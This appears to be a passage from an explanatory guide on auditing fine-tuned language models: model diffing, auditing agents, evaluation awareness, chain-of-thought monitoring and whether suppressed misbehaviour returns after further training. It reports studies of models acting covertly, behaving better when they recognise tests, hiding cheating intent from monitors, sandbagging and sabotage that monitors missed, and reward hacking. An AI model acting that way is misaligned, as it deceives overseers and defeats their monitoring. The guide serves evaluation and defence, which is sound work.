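Kassem and colleagues say that MNEME finds correlations and can't prove that an intervention caused a side effect. In the ICML version, they add that retraining a model on texts that strongly activate the affected features partly reversed the damage. This fits their account, but chemistry texts might restore chemistry knowledge even if the features had nothing to do with its loss. A better test is to steer the model with a feature and see whether the side effect appears or disappears, as researchers did with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

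It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe one solution, which is to train an autoencoder on the original model and then update the autoencoder in stages, changing the model at one stage and the text at another. Researchers can then see which change altered the feature.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the idea to models with different designs, which would suit a company that moves its tutor to another supplier's model. The paper presents the method as a way to uncover "unknown unknowns" that researchers must then validate by other means.

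### Agents that go looking

All of these methods use texts chosen in advance, whereas an auditing agent chooses each message in response to the model's last reply. It can therefore find behaviour that appears only after several turns or under pressure. The best-known tool of this kind is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the tutor will do a pupil's coursework". An auditor model then plays the users and simulates any software tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. With 111 such instructions, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse across 14 leading models. According to Anthropic, testing an idea takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

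To find side effects, a developer has to audit the original and changed models with the same instructions, because a fault in the changed model may already exist in the original. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) did this for versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on chat data, with 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns for each version. Training on unfiltered data raised the average score by 0.13 on a scale where 10 is the most concerning, while training on data filtered with the help of a misalignment forecast raised it by 0.09. But in audits of up to 10 turns, the increases were 0.26 and 0.31 respectively, so the filter seemed to make things worse. A developer who tried only one length could draw the wrong conclusion about the filter.

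The results can also depend on what the auditor knows, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found when it gave auditors transcripts. The model may also recognise the simulation as a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make conversations more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. An agent still needs suggestions about where to look, so a list of unusual tokens or differences between answers can be a useful starting point.

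### Which comparison is worth its cost

For most developers, comparing answers is the place to start, because it needs no access to the models' internals and works for instructions and steering as well as fine-tuning. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 per description for the models that proposed and tested it, so 200 descriptions cost about $18. They also had to generate 16,000 to 82,000 answers for each set of prompts. The method is cheap enough to repeat before each release but too slow to monitor a model in use. A developer who mainly fears rare failures should have the judge compare answers side by side.

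Comparing next-token scores also takes little compute, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in any audit. It requires full scores from both models, which many suppliers don't provide, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

A crosscoder costs much more, because the developer has to run hundreds of millions of tokens through both models, train the crosscoder and label its features. It is most worthwhile after a large or risky change to the weights, such as unlearning, when the developer suspects a loss or a hidden tendency but doesn't know which prompts would reveal it. After a small change to a homework tutor, the money would be better spent on examining more of its answers to real pupils.

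Auditing agents are worth using when the model holds long conversations or uses tools, and when a rare failure could do serious harm. The developer should add any side effect found, by whatever method, to the fixed list and measure it on fresh prompts. For example, if the retrained tutor sets extra homework, the company needs to know how often.

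## How to check that a suppressed behaviour is gone and not hidden

Suppose the tutor's company finds sycophancy in 40 of 100 test conversations before a fix and in 2 of 100 afterwards. The tendency may be gone, or it may survive in settings the company didn't test. Those settings include real lessons if the model can tell them from tests. If the company counted cases by reading the tutor's reasoning, the tutor may still approve wrong answers without writing down why. The fix may also fail the next time someone trains the model.

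| What has happened | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour survives in untested settings | New kinds of conversation, cues from the training data, and prompts that look more or less like a test | The rate rises outside the original test |
| The reasoning text no longer shows it | Count what the model does, without using the text | The conduct continues although a monitor raises fewer alarms |
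| More training will bring it back | Train a copy of the model further and repeat the test | The rate climbs again |
| The behaviour is gone | All of these | Every rate stays low |

Testing can never fully establish the last row. If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

highest rate still plausible ≈ 3/n

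A test with no failures in 300 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 lessons. That limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. For example, after ordinary safety training on chats, Anthropic's reward-hacking models still showed much of their misbehaviour when they worked with tools.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and misbehave in use.

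OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, principles against covert action and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. On 26 tests that differed from the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

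The trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in a test. This alone can lower the measured rate, because

measured rate = share of runs aware × rate when aware + share unaware × rate when unaware

Suppose a model acts covertly in 2 per cent of runs when it recognises a test and in 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises the test in 20 per cent of runs, the measured rate is 0.4 + 16 = 16.4 per cent. If training raises that share to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls by about two-thirds, to 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 per cent, but the model still acts covertly in 20 per cent of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests.

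To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Schoen and colleagues edited the models' written reasoning so that it did or did not treat the situation as a test, then let the models continue. The models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness caused part of the fall in covert actions.

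Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole result. For awareness alone to explain it, o3 would have had to recognise the test in at least about 97 per cent of runs after the training (1 − 0.4/13), even if it had never recognised one before. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so we can't measure the size of the effect by counting its remarks about tests.

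### Raising and lowering awareness

Editing the reasoning text affects only the awareness that a model states. Steering can also affect unstated awareness, because it changes the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards a test-like direction made three of the models it examined mention tests more often on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. The largest increase was about 3.5 times as great in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model as in the 32-billion-parameter version. A developer therefore can't compare two models' awareness by counting how often each mentions a test.

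*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) instead steers against evaluation awareness. The steering direction came from 16 pairs of phrases. In each pair, one phrase described the model as talking to a real user or being in deployment, and the other described it as facing an evaluator or a test. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, steering lowered the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent, and the refusal rate from 31.0 to 23.1 per cent.

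Refusals fell by 7.9 points and mentions of tests by only 3, so the drop in mentions is too small to explain all the lost refusals. The model may have refused some of those tasks only because it recognised a test without saying so, or the direction may weaken refusal directly, as the JSON direction did in the study of steering and safeguards. Changing selected neurons suppressed mentions of tests far more than steering did at similar refusal rates, so refusal does not simply rise and fall with how often the model mentions tests.

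A developer can partly separate these explanations by steering the original model as well as the repaired one. If misbehaviour rises by 8 points in both, the steering itself probably caused the rise. If it rises only in the repaired model, the repair probably depends on recognising tests. The developer also has to check that the steered text stays coherent, since one model in the Olmo study returned empty answers at some steering strengths.

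Changing the prompt is simpler than steering and may work better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular trait so that they can study it. This model's output contains a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. Stating that the model was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Steering also had less effect than the prompts. A more capable model might still treat the scenario as a test despite such a statement, so the tutor's company should also replay real messages from pupils, including their spelling mistakes and half-finished questions.

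Mitigations for sycophancy need this check too. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming features, and that models trained to be more sycophantic seemed better at noticing signs of a test. A fix that makes the tutor less sycophantic could change how often it recognises tests, so its scores before and after the fix would not measure the same thing. The result also means that a rise in evaluation awareness alone is not evidence of scheming.

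### When the reasoning text goes quiet

Developers use a second model to read chains of thought and flag plans to misbehave. Penalising the flagged thoughts during training can hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that, under enough of this pressure, a model that had been cheating on its tasks stopped writing about its intention to cheat but went on cheating. The monitor's alarms alone would have made the training look successful.

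The number of alarms depends on two things:

alarms = cases of misbehaviour × share of cases that the monitor detects

If a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor detects 80 per cent of cases, it raises 80 alarms. A fall to 40 could mean that misbehaviour has halved, or that the monitor now detects only 40 per cent of it. To tell these apart, the developer needs cases where the model's behaviour can be verified without reading its reasoning. For a coding model, a program can check whether the model altered the tests. For the tutor, the company can plant wrong products, count how many the tutor approves, and check how many of those approvals a monitor catches from the reasoning text.

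OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for a monitor's ability to predict such properties of a model's behaviour. In its earlier findings, reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability by much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning as reassuring.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened that reassurance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking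 text. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade. Even so, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing the overall decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both claims can be true, but if the flags depended partly on the reasoning text, some of the fall could come from poorer detection, and the count alone can't show how much. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

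Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

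A policy against showing graders the reasoning doesn't guarantee that they never see it. OpenAI had such a policy when it discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought in some training runs for several released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. A developer should therefore inspect what each grader receives, and measure monitorability even when the graders see only the answer.

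### When more training brings it back

A model that passes all of these tests may still relapse. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues built two model organisms, suppressed the models' faults by several methods, and then trained the repaired models further.

One model organism cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. (The hint tests for chains of thought use similar cues.) The other, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to ordinary questions without any particular cue. For the cheating model, the researchers could write examples aimed at the fault that had a cue in the question and sound reasoning in the answer. For the insecure-code model, they had to use 500 examples of general safe behaviour.

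They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy good answers, with a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of several written to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model writes four answers, each scored 1 if it picks the correct option and −1 if it picks the planted one. If three pick the planted option and one picks the correct option, the average is −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.87, and the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.7. If all four pick the planted option, no answer scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

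He and colleagues added their own method, PEARL. It saves bad answers from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points, has the model continue from there, and rewards continuations that recover. The method is a response to earlier evidence that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has started a bad answer tends to continue it.

The cheating rate below is the share of questions where the model answers correctly without a cue but gives the planted answer with one. The results are for GPT-OSS-20B on 200 questions.

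| | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Accuracy without a cue, after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 58.7% |

The model cheated 26.1 per cent of the time before it was trained to cheat, and 70.3 per cent after that training but before suppression. Training on reasoning problems unrelated to cheating roughly doubled the suppressed rate for all three methods, though each had at first seemed to cure the behaviour. A developer could easily do such training without seeing it as a risk.

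The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time before suppression. Here unrelated reasoning data did not revive the fault, but more insecure code did, to very different degrees:

| | Misaligned answers after suppression | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
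| Supervised, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had similar rates at the start, so the first column was little help in predicting which would last. It was even more misleading for a supervised variant that taught recovery from the same half-finished bad answers. On 48 new questions, this variant had the lowest rate of four methods straight after suppression, at 1.2 per cent, but the highest after the insecure code, at 12.5 per cent.

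PEARL's advantage comes partly from extra computation, since it generates up to three times as many answers per prompt. When He and colleagues ran plain reinforcement learning with the same number of answers and no supervised stage, it reached only 1.5 per cent after the insecure code, against 0.12 per cent for PEARL. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning withstood 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did, probably because the fine-tuning data targeted the cue directly.

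The choice of judge also affected the results. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward for reinforcement learning on the insecure-code model and also scored the results, so the model could have learned to produce answers that this judge rates well. Three other judges confirmed PEARL's low rate, but for supervised fine-tuning straight after suppression they gave rates of 3.8, 8.3 and 12.1 per cent. A company with a limit of 5 per cent would have passed that model using one judge and failed it using either of the other two.

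### What suppression cost in ability

A broken model can get an excellent score for suppression. When He and colleagues applied unlearning to the cheating Qwen3-4B, it stopped choosing the planted answer and its cheating rate fell from 71.9 to 0.6 per cent, but it answered only 0.7 per cent of the questions with cues correctly. It still scored 39.5 per cent on questions without cues, down from 46.8 before unlearning, so a test that used only those questions would have missed most of the damage.

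Reinforcement learning without a supervised stage failed on this model. Cheating stayed at 74.8 per cent, and accuracy without cues fell from the original model's 53.8 per cent to 25.1 per cent. Adding a supervised stage first cut cheating to 1.3 per cent but left accuracy at 40.8 per cent. Many developers would prefer the result of supervised training alone, which was 3.9 per cent cheating and 47.4 per cent accuracy. PEARL did better than supervised training alone, with 1.6 per cent cheating and 49.7 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was also below the original model's.

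PEARL left the insecure-code model with 53.3 per cent accuracy on the exam questions, compared with 55.2 per cent for the original. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 1.9-point difference could reflect no real loss or a noticeable one.

### Deciding whether to release

A developer can combine these checks into a procedure, and should write down the limits before seeing any results.

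1. Measure the original model. The company scores the target behaviour, the closest related behaviours under pressure, and general ability. It also records how often the model mentions tests, and how many verified cases a monitor detects from the reasoning text.
2. Hold things out of training. New wordings of familiar prompts are not enough. The company should keep back whole kinds of conversation, some real messages from pupils, and at least one judge that had no part in the training. No grader should see the reasoning text.
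3. Apply the fix and repeat every measurement, including versions of the prompts that look more and less like a test.
4. Train a copy further on the kind of data the company expects to use next, then test it again. If outsiders will be able to train the model, the company should also try data that teaches the fault.
5. Have someone outside the project argue against release. In OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team writes a dissenting report and each senior reviewer has a veto.

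The table gives invented results for the tutor to show how the limits work. Each rate comes from 300 conversations, except in the monitor row. The company compares each upper limit with the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, so that a small test is unlikely to pass by luck.

| Measurement | Before | After | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, original test | 40% | 2% | 8% | Pass |
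| Wrong answers approved, essays and history | 38% | 4% | 8% | Pass |
| Wrong answers approved, real pupils' messages | 41% | 14% | 8% | Block |
| Right answers rejected | 3% | 4% | 8% | Pass |
| Approvals in pupils' messages that the monitor detects | 98 of 123 | 12 of 42 | At least 70% | Block |
| Wrong answers approved after further training | – | 4% | 8% | Pass |

The company should not release this tutor. The fix works much less well on messages from real pupils than in the test, so the tutor may be recognising the test, or the messages may differ in some other way. The monitor also catches a much smaller share of sycophantic replies than it did before the fix. On real pupils' messages, its alarms fell by 88 per cent, but sycophancy fell by only 66 per cent.

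The limits should depend on the harm. A tutor that approves a few wrong sums might go to a small group of pupils while the company watches the results. For a model that could sabotage its operators' work, one verified case of deliberate concealment should stop release until someone has explained it. If the suppression does not survive further training, the company should not release the weights. If the company controls all later training, it can instead require a new test after each round. There is no accepted threshold for monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants monitorability to be the first check that laboratories share, but has not set a pass mark.

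Retesting is necessary whenever the weights, the instructions, the tools or the supplier's model change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically call for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its stricter standards.

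Testing after deployment matters because some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The tutor's company can do the same with the 42 messages on which its fix failed. Once it has used them to improve the fix, they are no longer held out, so it needs new messages from pupils for the next decision.
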